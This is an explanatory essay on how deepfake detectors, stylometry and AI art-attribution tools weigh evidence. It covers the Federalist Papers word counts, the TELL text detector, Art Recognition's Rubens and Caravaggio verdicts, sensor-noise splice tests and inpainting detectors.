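Dugelay and colleagues' detector uses a logarithmic frequency scale, where a change of speed shifts all the peaks by the same distance. It slides a learned pattern of peaks along the spectrum and keeps the best match, whose position also gives an estimate of the speed change. They describe it as near-perfect at the speeds they tested, from 0.7 to 1.4 times the original. As with the highest-scoring patches, the threshold has to be set using authentic tracks that went through the same search.

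In synthetic speech, the vocoder often does the upsampling, so it can leave peaks for the same reason. MelGAN's designers chose the vocoder's filter sizes specifically to weaken these peaks. Speech detectors can also learn cues unrelated to upsampling, and these may not carry over to other kinds of sound. *Interpretable All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection with Audio LLMs via Frequency-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audio language model trained on speech scored 99% on speech from unfamiliar generators but 66% on singing. The same model trained on singing scored 40% on speech.

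About 90% of the clips in the speech collection are fake, so a detector that labelled every clip "fake" would score about 90%. Another model's 89.99% on speech is therefore less impressive than it looks, and a score of 40% means the detector missed more than half of the fakes. The datasets left out partly faked clips, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors would detect one altered sentence in a real recording.

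### Learned classifiers and reconstruction tests

Most detectors of generated images are neural networks trained on pictures labelled real or generated. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, and the network can come to rely on any statistical difference between the two groups. The evidence behind a verdict could therefore be local, redundant or thin.

The training method affects how much of the picture a network uses. *Look Closer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training on small crops. One averages the scores of all the crops before calculating the error, so a few confident crops can make up for many poor ones. The other calculates an error for each crop separately. Trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on eight generators, one network averaged 80% accuracy with the first method and 95% with the second. Model selection may explain part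 of the gap, because Zhang and colleagues chose some versions of their models by their test results and could not recover how they had chosen others. On a harder dataset, choosing a version by its test results raised one model's accuracy from 68% to 71%.

The finished detector averages its probabilities over several crops. On a second benchmark, its accuracy was 87% with one crop, 92% with 16, 93% with 64, and slightly below 93% with 128 or 256. One crop does nearly as well as many combined, so the crops provide mostly the same evidence. Accuracy would level off like this if the crops were correlated, and many of them overlap.

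A reconstruction test needs no labelled examples. Some generators, including Stable Diffusion, first produce a compact code, which a decoder turns into pixels. A matching encoder turns pictures into codes. The test encodes the disputed image, decodes the result and measures how much the image has changed. An image from such a decoder should change little, but a photograph should change more because it contains details that the decoder cannot reproduce.

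The score summarises changes over the whole image, so the evidence is spread out. The minimum number of patches needed has to be tested for each generator. A map of the changes is easy to draw but hard to interpret, because grass is harder to reconstruct than a blank wall in any picture, real or generated. The overseer therefore needs maps of similar authentic photographs for comparison.

An overseer can learn little from a reconstruction score without knowing which network measured the change and whether the images were resized. Zhou and Wang tested such a score on 800 real images and 700 from seven generators. They report the probability that a random generated image gets a more suspicious score than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Replacing only the network that measures the change raised this probability from 0.740 to 0.825. Analysing images at their original resolution instead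 of resizing them lowered it from 0.911 to 0.528 for the generator BigGAN but raised it from 0.834 to 0.989 for Midjourney.

Zhou and Wang also tested a method that adds slight noise to an image and measures how much a pretrained network's description of it changes. The method assumes that the description changes less for real photographs. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 0.53 with very little noise, 0.41 with more and 0.15 with a lot. With that much noise, an overseer would have done better by reversing the verdicts.

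### One simple patch or all patches

Chen, Yao and Niu's detector classifies an image from a single patch. It resizes the image, takes 64 random patches and keeps the one whose neighbouring pixels differ least, such as a piece of clear sky. It enlarges this patch, filters out everything except fine noise and passes the noise to a classifier. They reason that generators reproduce detailed areas better than the faint noise that a real camera leaves even in plain areas. An enhanced version, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 90.6% accuracy on GenImage, a large dataset with images from eight generators.

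This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' claim that all patches matter, but both groups found that the evidence in a generated image is often redundant. They disagree about whether simple patches are special, and a test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that these patches are not. Using one sixteenth of each face image, their detectors scored 98.66% with the simplest patch, 98.78% with a random one and 94.91% with the most complex, compared with 99.01% for the whole image.

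An accurate heatmap for the single-patch detector would be blank except for the plainest patch, even for an authentic photograph. A box around the sky would show only that the sky was the plainest patch sampled. A detector that used every patch equally would have an almost uniform heatmap, with no region worth inspecting.

Yang and colleagues drew heatmaps by blacking out one patch at a time and recording how far the score for "generated" fell. The detectors that worked better on unfamiliar generators had more even maps. A map with a few bright spots may therefore show only which patches the detector learned to use.

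### Shortcuts

A detector can also reach high accuracy from a single patch by learning a shortcut, a cue that separates the groups in the dataset but has nothing to do with generation. GenImage's real photographs came from JPEG files, while its generated images are PNG files. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each, which leaves traces almost everywhere. A detector could score well on such a dataset by recognising these traces and calling every image without them generated.

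In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed that detectors trained on GenImage learn from differences in compression and size between the real and generated images. After they removed both differences from the data, two standard networks became more than 11 percentage points more accurate on images from generators not used in training. Relying on those differences had apparently kept the networks from learning traces that more generators share.

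Both single-patch results, Chen and colleagues' 90.6% and the 90% that Yang and colleagues got by repeating one patch across the frame, have this weakness because they come from GenImage. JPEG traces are redundant evidence too, so we can't tell from either figure how much of the accuracy came from signs of generation.

To expose a shortcut, testers need a dataset whose real and generated files match in format, size and processing history. A detector that relied on a difference removed by the matching will become less accurate. Converting the real photographs from JPEG to PNG is not enough, because the JPEG traces remain in the pixels. Zhou and Wang instead saved every image as a high-quality JPEG before testing the effect of stronger compression. This match is still imperfect, because the real photographs have been compressed as JPEGs twice and the generated images once.

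The correction mattered most for claims about robustness. One version of the reconstruction test had seemed to improve under heavy compression, from 0.740 to 0.762, but after the correction the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from BigGAN images. Results on uncompressed images changed by only about 0.01, perhaps because these tests aren't trained on the dataset and so have less opportunity to learn its shortcuts.

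Similar problems occur with sound. In a speech dataset, the real recordings might begin with half a second of silence while the synthetic ones begin with the first word. A detector could then tell the clips apart by the silence and ignore the speech. Testers can check for this by trimming the silence from every clip or adding the same silence to all of them. Dugelay and colleagues took their genuine music tracks from one collection and their generated tracks from others, so differences in encoding might also have helped their detector.

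A heatmap can reveal some shortcuts but not others. If a detector relies on silence, an accurate heatmap will be bright at the start of the recording, before anyone speaks, and an attentive overseer will notice. But if it relies on JPEG compression, which affects the whole image, an accurate heatmap will look much like one from a detector that has learned real traces of generation across the whole image.

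### What survives recompression, sharing and re-photographing

Disputed files rarely come straight from a generator or camera. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* measured how sharing affects detection by sending 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through social media and messaging platforms two to six times. The researchers made a second set of copies by scanning printouts or by photographing printouts, screens and projections. They tested 17 detectors and 10 vision-language models. The table gives selected results, listing for each system the share of generated images it recognised, then the share of real images.

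| System | Original files | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% / 95.5% | 92.8% / 95.1% | 64.3% / 96.2% |
| DIRE | 89.7% / 98.3% | 90.3% / 97.9% | 1.4% / 98.9% |
| SAFE | 98.3% / 88.2% | 0.9% / 98.9% | 2.3% / 98.8% |
| AIDE | 79.0% / 78.9% | 74.7% / 78.8% | 76.0% / 83.1% |
| Single simple patch (Chen and colleagues) | 61.3% / 64.5% | 40.6% / 70.3% | 32.6% / 79.9% |
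| GPT-4o, without special training | 96.3% / 92.7% | 79.4% / 90.0% | 69.2% / 76.9% |

The detectors had an advantage because the researchers had fine-tuned them on part of the same dataset. Even so, 14 of the 17 detected fewer generated images after sharing, and 16 detected fewer after scanning or re-photographing. The single-patch detector scored 90.6% on GenImage but did little better than guessing on this dataset, even with the original files.

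Most failures were generated images passing as real. SAFE recognised more generated images than any other detector on the original files, but almost none after sharing. After sharing, it flagged 0.9% of the generated images and 1.1% of the real ones, so a flag was no evidence that an image was generated. DRCT-ConvB did better. A flag from it had a likelihood ratio of about 21 on the original files and still about 17 after re-photographing. The absence of a flag weakened much more as evidence, from favouring authenticity by about 15 to 1 to favouring it by less than 3 to 1.

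Results from 2026 also show substantial losses. The best version of Zhang and colleagues' patch detector fell from 93.4% to 86.8% when they halved the images' resolution, and to 80.7% after JPEG compression. They could not establish how strong the compression was, so nobody can yet repeat that test. On Chameleon, a collection of especially realistic images, one version recognised 97% of the real pictures but only 38% of the generated ones, even though they had chosen that version for its results on Chameleon. In Zhou and Wang's corrected test, the better reconstruction score fell from 0.835 to 0.775 under heavy compression.

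Sharing a picture usually shrinks and recompresses it, which weakens fine noise and can move or erase spectral peaks. If someone displays a generated picture on a screen and photographs it, the new file is a real photograph with that camera's sensor fingerprint. A fingerprint test would correctly match the file to the camera, so the examiner would also need evidence that the camera had photographed the scene itself, not a screen.

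## How authorship and artistic style are attributed

Image and sound detectors add up traces that are mostly too faint for anyone to see or hear, but many of the useful traces in writing are ordinary words that any reader can count. Stylometry, the quantitative study of literary style (Programming Historian, 2018), depends on writers being fairly consistent. One writer may habitually use "upon" where another uses "on", whatever the subject, and neither may notice.

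### Counting words in the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay anonymously published 77 newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison later disagreed about who had written 12 of the essays. The two men's prose is hard to tell apart. In the undisputed essays, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

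Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, compared how often Hamilton and Madison used particular words. They distrusted words such as "war", whose frequency depends on the topic, and preferred function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that appear in writing on any topic. The single word that best distinguished the two men was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

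To turn a count into evidence, they needed the probability of that count for each writer. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs. Suppose an essay is $w$ thousand words long and contains a word $x$ times, and the two writers use that word at rates of $\mu_H$ and $\mu_M$ per thousand. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$\ell(x) = x\log\frac{\mu_H}{\mu_M} - w(\mu_H - \mu_M).$$

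A positive value favours Hamilton and a negative one favours Madison. For "upon" in a 2,000-word essay, each use adds log 18, or 2.89, and the second term subtracts 5.67. An essay that never uses the word favours Madison by about 290 to 1. With one use, the odds for Madison fall to 16 to 1. With two they are about even, and with three they favour Hamilton by 20 to 1.

Most words are much weaker evidence. The next table uses rates that Mosteller and Wallace simplified from the real ones for a teaching example.

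| Word | Hamilton's rate per 1,000 | Madison's rate per 1,000 | Count in a 2,000-word essay | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| also | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | −2.27 |
| an | 6 | 4.5 | 7 | −0.99 |
| because | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Sum | | | | −3.16 |

The sum favours Madison by about 24 to 1. If the essay also contained no "upon", the sum would be −8.83, or about 6,800 to 1.

The main study added up the evidence from 30 words in this way and attributed all 12 disputed essays to Madison. "Upon" contributed a lot, but eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together contributed more. Mosteller and Wallace had not expected such dull words to work best.

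The odds depend heavily on the model. A writer's rate of using a word varies from one essay to the next, so very high and very low counts are more common than the Poisson distribution predicts. Mosteller and Wallace therefore also used the negative binomial distribution, which allows for this variation. In one essay known to be Madison's, the odds for Madison from the word "according" are about 14,000 to 1 under the Poisson model but only 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. For another essay, switching models changed the total odds by a factor of 22,000.

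They also reduced their log odds by about 15% to allow for error in their estimates of the two writers' rates, and by about 9% because words are not independent of one another. After adjustment, the odds for Madison were 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, 800 to 1 for No. 56, and higher for the other ten. They still thought that odds of thousands to one might be too extreme, since the model does not account for arithmetical blunders or the possibility that Madison heavily rewrote essays by Hamilton.

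A simpler analysis in the same paper measured how much better a detector performs on the texts used to choose its evidence than on other texts. Mosteller and Wallace used half of the essays of known authorship to select 20 words and set their weights. The two writers' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on that half, but only 4.5 apart on the other half. "Upon" worked as well on the second half as on the first, while the words that seemed most likely to depend on the topic became much less useful. This analysis slightly favored Hamilton as the author of No. 55.

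### What a reader of the essay can check

An overseer can't confirm an essay's author by reading one passage, even with the whole essay available. A 200-word passage without "upon" favours Madison by less than 2 to 1, because more than half of Hamilton's passages of that length lack the word too. Much of the evidence for Madison is the absence of Hamilton's favourite words from thousands of words of text, which no quotation can show. Quotations can also mislead. At his usual rate, Madison would have used "upon" about 19 times in the 114,000 words of his that Mosteller and Wallace had, and quoting only those sentences could make him look like Hamilton.

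But she can recount the words with a search function, checking 30 counts in an hour, and then redo the sum. An overseer without the essay can ask two people to count separately and compare their tables. Neither could do this with a neural network that classifies photographs, because its internal measurements usually have no names and nobody can count them by eye.

Besides a correct recount, the overseer needs to know which other texts the writers' usual rates come from, and she needs the right edition. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that was removed in the later edition Mosteller and Wallace mainly used. Restoring it makes the odds for Madison about 16 times smaller, though they remain above a million to one before the adjustments.

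### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace had to model the distribution of every word. John Burrows, an Australian literary scholar, later proposed a method called Delta that needs much less work, and Stein and Argamon, in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, describe it as particularly simple yet effective. An analyst takes the $n$ most frequent words in a collection of texts by several writers. For each word $i$, she calculates its mean rate $\mu_i$ across the collection and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. She then expresses the word's rate in a text $T$, written $f_i(T)$, as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

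$$z_i(T) = \frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Delta is the average difference between the disputed text $D$ and a candidate's known writing $A$:

$$\Delta(D,A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(D)-z_i(A)\right|.$$

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match. Here is an example with three words and invented values of $z$.

| Word | Disputed text | Writer A | Writer B | Difference from A | Difference from B |
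|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| to | −0.7 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| upon | −0.6 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Delta | | | | 1.80 | 0.27 |

The disputed text is much closer to writer B. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps very frequent words such as "the" from outweighing the rest. As with the Federalist calculation, the overseer can see how much each word contributed and recount the words.

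Delta measures distance and does not give a probability. Some candidate always has the smallest value, even if the true author is not on the list, so an analyst should report how small Delta usually is when two texts share an author. Delta results for the Federalist Papers match Mosteller and Wallace's attribution of the disputed essays to Madison, except for No. 55.

### Passages cited as signs of AI writing

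Some newer detectors of AI-generated text point to specific passages as evidence. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents one such detector, TELL, built for users such as professors who must decide whether a student wrote an essay. TELL copies out the whole text and marks words or phrases as signs of AI or human writing. It gives a reason and a score for each, then an overall verdict.

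On 5,000 test texts, TELL had a 92.7% chance of scoring a random AI-generated text as more suspicious than a random human one. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, it caught 63.8% of the AI-generated ones. A flag at that threshold is therefore useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 64. Two detectors that give no reasons caught 59.0% and 58.3% at the same false positive rate.

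That ratio applies to the verdict as a whole, and the marked phrases need separate evidence. In one of Creo and Ranganath's examples, an AI-generated paragraph names Berlin as the capital of France and Aldi as the most French of supermarkets. TELL marked "its vibrant capital" as typical of AI because it sounds like a travel brochure. People write travel brochures too, so the phrase is weak evidence of AI generation for the same reason as smooth skin in a portrait.

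TELL gave "Aldi" a higher score, 0.88 out of 1, on the grounds that such a basic factual error is a strong sign of AI. The error is real and easy to check, but Creo and Ranganath disclose that the joke about Aldi was their own idea. TELL had marked the words just before "Aldi", "most French supermarket", as a sign of human humour, so it cited two parts of one joke as evidence for opposite conclusions.

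Another example describes a programme with 24 students, of whom 15 chose robotics, 12 debate and 9 art, with nobody in more than one club. TELL flagged these figures as contradictory because they add up to 36. A professor can confirm the error in seconds and lower the grade, but students also make arithmetic mistakes without using AI, so the error doesn't establish who wrote the text.

The training method gives little reason to think TELL's explanations describe how it decides. Creo and Ranganath had another language model, GPT-5.5, write most of the first training examples. GPT-5.5 was given a human text and an AI-edited version, was told which was which, and had to write reasons as if it had seen only one of them. It was instructed to make most of the reasons support the known answer and 20% to 40% support the opposite one. It was also told to use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe",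 so the modest tone of TELL's reasons is partly a learned style. Later training rewarded TELL for matching the correct label and for giving reasons that a third language model rated as credible.

Five language models judged the quality of TELL's reasons by comparing its comments on 200 texts with those of human experts. They preferred TELL's comments 72.3% of the time. The models looked at qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, but a reason can have these qualities without being faithful or sufficient. Creo and Ranganath say they could not afford an evaluation by people. They also looked through some of TELL's mistakes and often found nothing in the text that could identify its origin. Any passage the detector cites from such a text is likely to be a poor reason.

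### Ears, pen strokes and fractals

Some arguments about who made a painting also rest on details, and others on totals. Giovanni Morelli, a nineteenth-century Italian connoisseur trained in medicine, recommended looking at minor details such as earlobes, hands and fingernails. He reasoned that a painter draws these largely from habit, while an imitator concentrates on more conspicuous features such as the face. An overseer can check part of such an argument herself by comparing the disputed ear with ears from accepted works. She still needs to know how much the ears he painted vary and whether his pupils learned to draw them the same way.

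A statistical study of a drawing gives a viewer less visible evidence to examine. In 2004 Siwei Lyu, Daniel Rockmore and Hany Farid analysed 13 drawings that scholars had attributed to Pieter Bruegel the Elder. Experts now accept eight and regard five as imitations. The researchers divided each scan into windows and applied a wavelet transform, which separates an image into detail of different sizes and directions. They summarised how strong and how predictable that detail was, then measured how far apart the drawings were on these statistics. The accepted drawings were closer to one another than to the imitations.

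No single pen stroke is enough to show this result, so a crop would not help anyone check it. Another laboratory could repeat the calculation from the same scans. But 13 drawings are too few to show how often the method would reject a genuine Bruegel or accept a good imitation, and the group each drawing belonged to was already known.

The dispute over Jackson Pollock shows what can go wrong when a statistic has too few comparisons. In 1999 the physicist Richard Taylor and two colleagues reported that Pollock's poured paintings are fractal, meaning that similar patterns recur at different sizes. To measure this, an analyst lays a grid of squares of width $L$ over the painting and counts the squares that contain paint, $N(L)$. In a fractal pattern,

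$$N(L) \propto L^{-D},$$

where $D$, the fractal dimension, lies between 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a completely filled surface. If $D$ is 1.7, halving the width of the squares multiplies the count by $2^{1.7}$, or about 3.2. Taylor later used a set of such criteria to examine paintings of disputed origin.

In 2006 Katherine Jones-Smith and Harsh Mathur objected that the analysis covered too narrow a range of square sizes to establish that the paintings were fractal. They also showed that crude freehand drawings, including one made up of stars, could meet the published criteria. Taylor's group disputed their analysis. Whether or not the paintings are fractal, meeting the criteria is weak evidence of authorship if many other works meet them too.

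### Art Recognition's case

The Swiss company Art Recognition sells assessments of paintings based on photographs. Holland reports in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, a 2026 CNN article, that the company has built models for more than 200 artists. The company trains each model on accepted works by the artist and on similar pictures the artist did not make, such as copies, forgeries and AI-generated imitations. It divides the pictures into patches so that the model can learn from brushwork as well as composition.

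Carina Popovici, its chief executive, argues that close imitations in the second set force a model to learn the difference between Caravaggio and his followers. The company also balances the two sets by subject and genre, so that a model can't succeed just by recognising portraits. Popovici says the company's models rejected, with very high probabilities, many paintings by Wolfgang Beltracchi, a forger who had deceived experts. The company rated a disputed Van Gogh self-portrait in Oslo 97% likely to be genuine, and researchers who later studied the painting's materials and the artist's letters also concluded that it was genuine.

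These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often the model rejects genuine works that it didn't see in training. An overseer needs that figure because a model that rejected nearly everything would also have rejected every Beltracchi forgery.

In 2025 the company assessed a version of Rubens's *The Bath of Diana* in a French private collection, long thought to be a copy. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens's most famous works?*, gives the scores for its 29 patches:

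| Probability that Rubens painted the patch | Patches | The company's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 10 | Clearly authentic |
| 60% to 80% | 8 | Authentic |
| 50% to 60% | 7 | Inconclusive |
| Below 50% | 4 | Clearly not authentic |

The figure of Diana was among the parts with low scores. Popovici concluded that the painting is partly by Rubens and suggested that his workshop might have painted the rest. Nils Büttner, who chairs the Centrum Rubenianum, the leading authority on Rubens attributions, disagreed and told Harris that a report on the painting's condition made clear that it was not an original.

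The company's verdict on *The Lute Player* departed further from established opinion. Three almost identical versions exist, and art historians broadly agree that Caravaggio painted the Hermitage and Wildenstein Collection versions. An auction house sold the third, from Badminton House, in 2001 as the work of someone in Caravaggio's circle. *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment* (Busiakiewicz, 2025) relays a report in *The Guardian* that Art Recognition gave the Badminton version an 85.7% probability of being by Caravaggio and returned a negative result for the Wildenstein version.

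Keith Christiansen, a former curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, wrote in 2007 that no modern scholar would consider the Badminton painting a Caravaggio. He also disputed the new findings. Clovis Whitfield, an art historian and dealer, owns the painting and so has a financial interest in its attribution. He replied that other experts support the attribution to Caravaggio and that the AI result "knocks Mr Christiansen off his perch". Christiansen's letter, as quoted, relies on the agreement of scholars and doesn't identify anything in the painting that an outsider could check.

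### What the experts object to

Büttner's essay *On AI and Connoisseurship* (CODART, 2023) raises broader objections, including one about the photographs. The best available image of Rubens's huge *Last Judgment* in Munich has about 30 pixels per square centimetre of canvas, so each pixel covers a square nearly 2 mm wide. In a life-size photograph of a small oil sketch at 300 dots per inch, each pixel is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide. A patch of 256 × 256 pixels would cover about 2 cm of the sketch's width, which might show a few brushstrokes, but 47 cm of the *Last Judgment*, which might show a whole torso. A model that treats the two patches as comparable may be learning as much about photography as about Rubens.

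Büttner's second objection is that a few pictures have to represent a large and varied body of work. The company had said that around 200 images were normally enough. Rubens painted about 1,800 compositions and 800 oil sketches, so 200 would be less than 8% of them. His paintings on wood and on canvas also have different underlayers, so they look different in photographs. Büttner wanted the company to disclose its pictures and its algorithm.

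He isn't opposed to the method in principle. After the essay appeared, he worked with Art Recognition on a set of training images for Van Dyck, and they published the results together in 2024. Researchers at the University of Bradford had used facial recognition on a disputed Madonna and called it "undoubtedly" Raphael's. Art Recognition gave an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint it, and has since released its Raphael dataset too.

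Jane Kallir, who wrote the catalogue of Egon Schiele's works, doubts that AI alone will ever reliably establish that an artist made a particular work (*In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*, 2026). She argues that photographs leave out a work's physical qualities and that few artists produced the thousands of pictures that training can require. An artist's style may also change over a career, which makes the comparison set less uniform. She points out that tests of pigment and other materials can rule an artist out but can't establish that the artist made the work.

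Kallir concludes that connoisseurship is not a science and that AI offers an "illusion of objective certainty". Her criticisms of the data are easier to accept than this conclusion. Whether Schiele made a drawing is a question of fact, even if people disagree about the drawing's quality. Experts can be wrong about authorship, as the Beltracchi affair showed, and their error rates matter as much as a model's.

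The models can't check the experts fully independently either, because experts decide which pictures go into the training sets, and their opinions change. The Rubenianum listed a fragment of another *Bath of Diana*, now in Rotterdam, as authentic in the 1990s but questioned it in 2016. A model trained on the earlier list could have learned from that fragment as an example of Rubens's own work.

### What a probability per patch can mean

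The scores for *The Bath of Diana* could be answers to either of two questions. If the question is whether Rubens painted the whole picture, and the patches are treated as independent, the odds from each patch can be multiplied together. A score of 80% amounts to odds of 4 to 1, assuming the model began with even odds. If the ten best patches score 80%, the next eight 60%, the next seven 50% and the last four 20%, the combined odds are about 105,000 to 1 for Rubens. That would be absurd, because the company thinks he did not paint the picture's main figure.

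The company instead treats each patch as a separate question about who painted that part, so the patches can't simply reinforce one another. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, two of every ten patches scored at 80% are not by Rubens, and the scores don't show which two. The reported cutoffs also make a patch at 49% "clearly not authentic" and one at 51% inconclusive, though the evidence is practically the same.

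Mixed scores do not necessarily mean mixed authorship. A later restorer may have painted over damage, a good copyist may have imitated drapery better than faces, or one person may have painted everything and the model may give uneven results. Rubens sold works he painted with his assistants, as well as copies they made of his designs. Büttner notes that Rubens and his assistants used the same prepared panels and even the same pots of paint, so tests of the materials often can't tell their work apart.

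To choose among these explanations, an overseer needs patch scores from paintings whose history is known. The most useful comparisons would be works Rubens painted alone, documented workshop pieces and later copies, all photographed in the same way. If a typical copy also has ten patches above 80%, the ten in the French painting are not evidence for Rubens. Photographing one painting twice under different lighting would show how much of the variation comes from the photography.

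The meaning of the 85.7% figure for *The Lute Player* also depends on the alternatives. The model's training covered shapes, colours and composition, but the three versions have almost the same composition because at least one of them copies another. A copyist who followed Caravaggio's design closely would reproduce those features, so they can't show which version is the original. The model must have accepted one version and rejected another because of something else, perhaps the brushwork, the condition of the paint or the photographs. Popovici concedes that the company can only speculate about how its models reach their conclusions.

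The choice of comparison set can make the same task look easy or hard. Colizzi, Soares da Costa Filho and Lorusso (2026), in *Attribution and Evaluation of Works of Art*, trained models on 1,578 images by 16 painters of Rembrandt's school, an average of about 100 each. Their best network was right about 72% of the time. It would probably have scored higher at separating Rembrandt from careless modern forgers, but that score would be little help in deciding whether Rembrandt or his pupil Aert de Gelder painted a particular portrait. They attributed one disputed portrait, *The Auctioneer*, only tentatively to De Gelder's circle.

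If the model started from even odds, the 85.7% for *The Lute Player* corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6. Kallir reports that around 95% of the works submitted to her institute as Schieles are fakes or misattributions. Among submissions like those, a ratio of 6 would raise the probability of authenticity from 5% to only 24%.

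## When a cited region can be checked

Some claims about a region are much easier to test than a patch score for the French *Bath of Diana*, which nobody could confirm by looking at the patch. If someone pasted a car into a photograph or changed one word of a recording, the evidence may lie in one place or in a mismatch between a few places. An overseer who knows where to look can often check it, but she also has to ask what innocent process could have left the same sign.

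### Splices and window size

When someone claims that an object was pasted into a photograph, the overseer usually receives a box or mask around the object and can check the claim by comparing the area inside it with the area outside. In the sensor-noise test described earlier, the camera's fingerprint should appear everywhere except in the pasted area, so the examiner slides a window across the photograph and looks for places where it is missing.

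The correlation of 0.044 between a matching photograph and the fingerprint in the earlier example is realistic. Kirchner and Johnson (2020) tested ten phones in *SPN-CNN* and found median correlations from 0.024 to 0.071 with a standard filter. At a correlation of 0.044, a window $w$ pixels wide that contains the fingerprint scores on average $0.044w$ standard deviations higher than one that lacks it. Suppose the examiner calls the fingerprint missing whenever the correlation is less than half the expected value.

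| Window width | Average gap, in standard deviations | Separate windows in 12 megapixels | False alarms in an untouched photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 2.8 | 2,930 | about 230 |
| 128 pixels | 5.6 | 732 | about 2 |
| 256 pixels | 11.3 | 183 | almost none |

Larger windows are more reliable, but they locate edits less precisely and can miss small ones. If the pasted object is $d$ pixels wide and the window is wider, the object removes only $d^2/w^2$ of the fingerprint in that window, so the gap shrinks to $0.044d^2/w$ standard deviations. An object 64 pixels wide lowers the score by 2.8 standard deviations in a window of its own size, but by only 0.7 in a 256-pixel window. The best window is about as large as the edit, but the examiner doesn't know that size in advance.

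Kirchner and Johnson report that the literature often recommends windows of about 64 × 64 pixels as a compromise. With windows of that size, on 55 manipulated photographs from one camera, a random altered pixel had a 75% chance of looking more suspicious than a random untouched one. A neural network trained to extract that camera's noise raised this to 82%. Compressed video needs larger windows. *Source Camera Verification from Strongly Stabilized Videos* (2019) found blocks of 50 × 50 and 100 × 100 pixels unreliable and many blocks of 250 × 250 too weak, and settled on 500 × 500. The same trade-off affects tests that look for differences in JPEG compression. In *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes* (2018), small-window detectors lost more reliability than large-window ones when the two compressions were of similar quality.

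A missing fingerprint can have an innocent cause. A black coat or an overexposed sky hides it, and busy texture weakens it, so a careful examiner compares the correlation in each window with the value expected for its brightness and texture. Camera software can also weaken the fingerprint. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) tested photographs whose processing differed from that of the reference photographs. With the false-positive rate held at 0.5%, performance on patches of 128 and 256 pixels fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The overseer should ask whether the suspicious area follows the outline of the supposed insertion or of something dark. Even if the area was edited, the edit may be harmless, since removing a dust spot also replaces the pixels underneath.

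### What detectors of inpainting respond to

Inpainting fills a masked area of a picture with new content, for example to replace a parked car with a hedge. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) show that most of the detectors they tested responded mainly to the picture outside the filled area, so a detector that flags the result may not have recognised the hedge.

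The reason is that editors based on Stable Diffusion and similar models work on the compact code described earlier, not directly on pixels. They encode the whole picture, change the part of the code under the mask and decode the result. The decoder redraws every pixel, including those outside the mask. The code has only an eighth of the picture's width and height, which leaves little room for the random fine noise of a camera sensor. Training also rewards the decoder for keeping its squared error small, and the best guess by that measure is the average of all the pictures that could have produced the code. For a picture $x$ and its code $z$,

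$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)\big].$$

The averaged picture keeps the variation in the first term and loses the second, which includes most of the noise. The background therefore has too little fine noise, even where it looks unchanged. Real decoders also train on other objectives, so this is an approximation. But passing photographs through the encoder and decoder without any editing reproduced 97% of the change that Nebioglu and colleagues measured in the background's frequency spectrum.

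To find out how much detectors depended on this change, they copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, leaving the inpainted object exactly as it was. They applied this operation, which they call inpainting exchange, to 30,000 inpainted pictures and measured how well detectors distinguished real photographs from edited ones.

| Detector | Accuracy on standard inpainting | Accuracy after the exchange |
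|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

B-Free scored 81.1%, but its accuracy was only 56% on edits covering no more than a fifth of the picture, and those edits made up 76% of the collection.

Further tests ruled out the possibility that the exchange had simply disrupted Corvi2023. It flagged 1% of untouched photographs but 91% of those that had only passed through the encoder and decoder. It still flagged 88% when real content replaced the inpainted object and the decoded background stayed. The object did contain some evidence, since Corvi2023 was right about 75% of the time when given only the masked area, but it made little use of that evidence when given the whole picture.

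People seem to have relied partly on the background too. In one study, 153 participants recognised 63.8% of the inpainted pictures before the exchange and 56.2% after it. Most of the drop came from pictures of faces, where the decoder can visibly damage details outside the mask.

The exchange can also happen outside the laboratory, because Photoshop's Generative Fill and other common tools can already keep the original background. When Nebioglu and colleagues ran such tools without modification, the accuracy of Corvi2023 and B-Free came within one to three points of the exchange results. Training on exchanged pictures helped only partly, since the best of four networks reached 75% on them.

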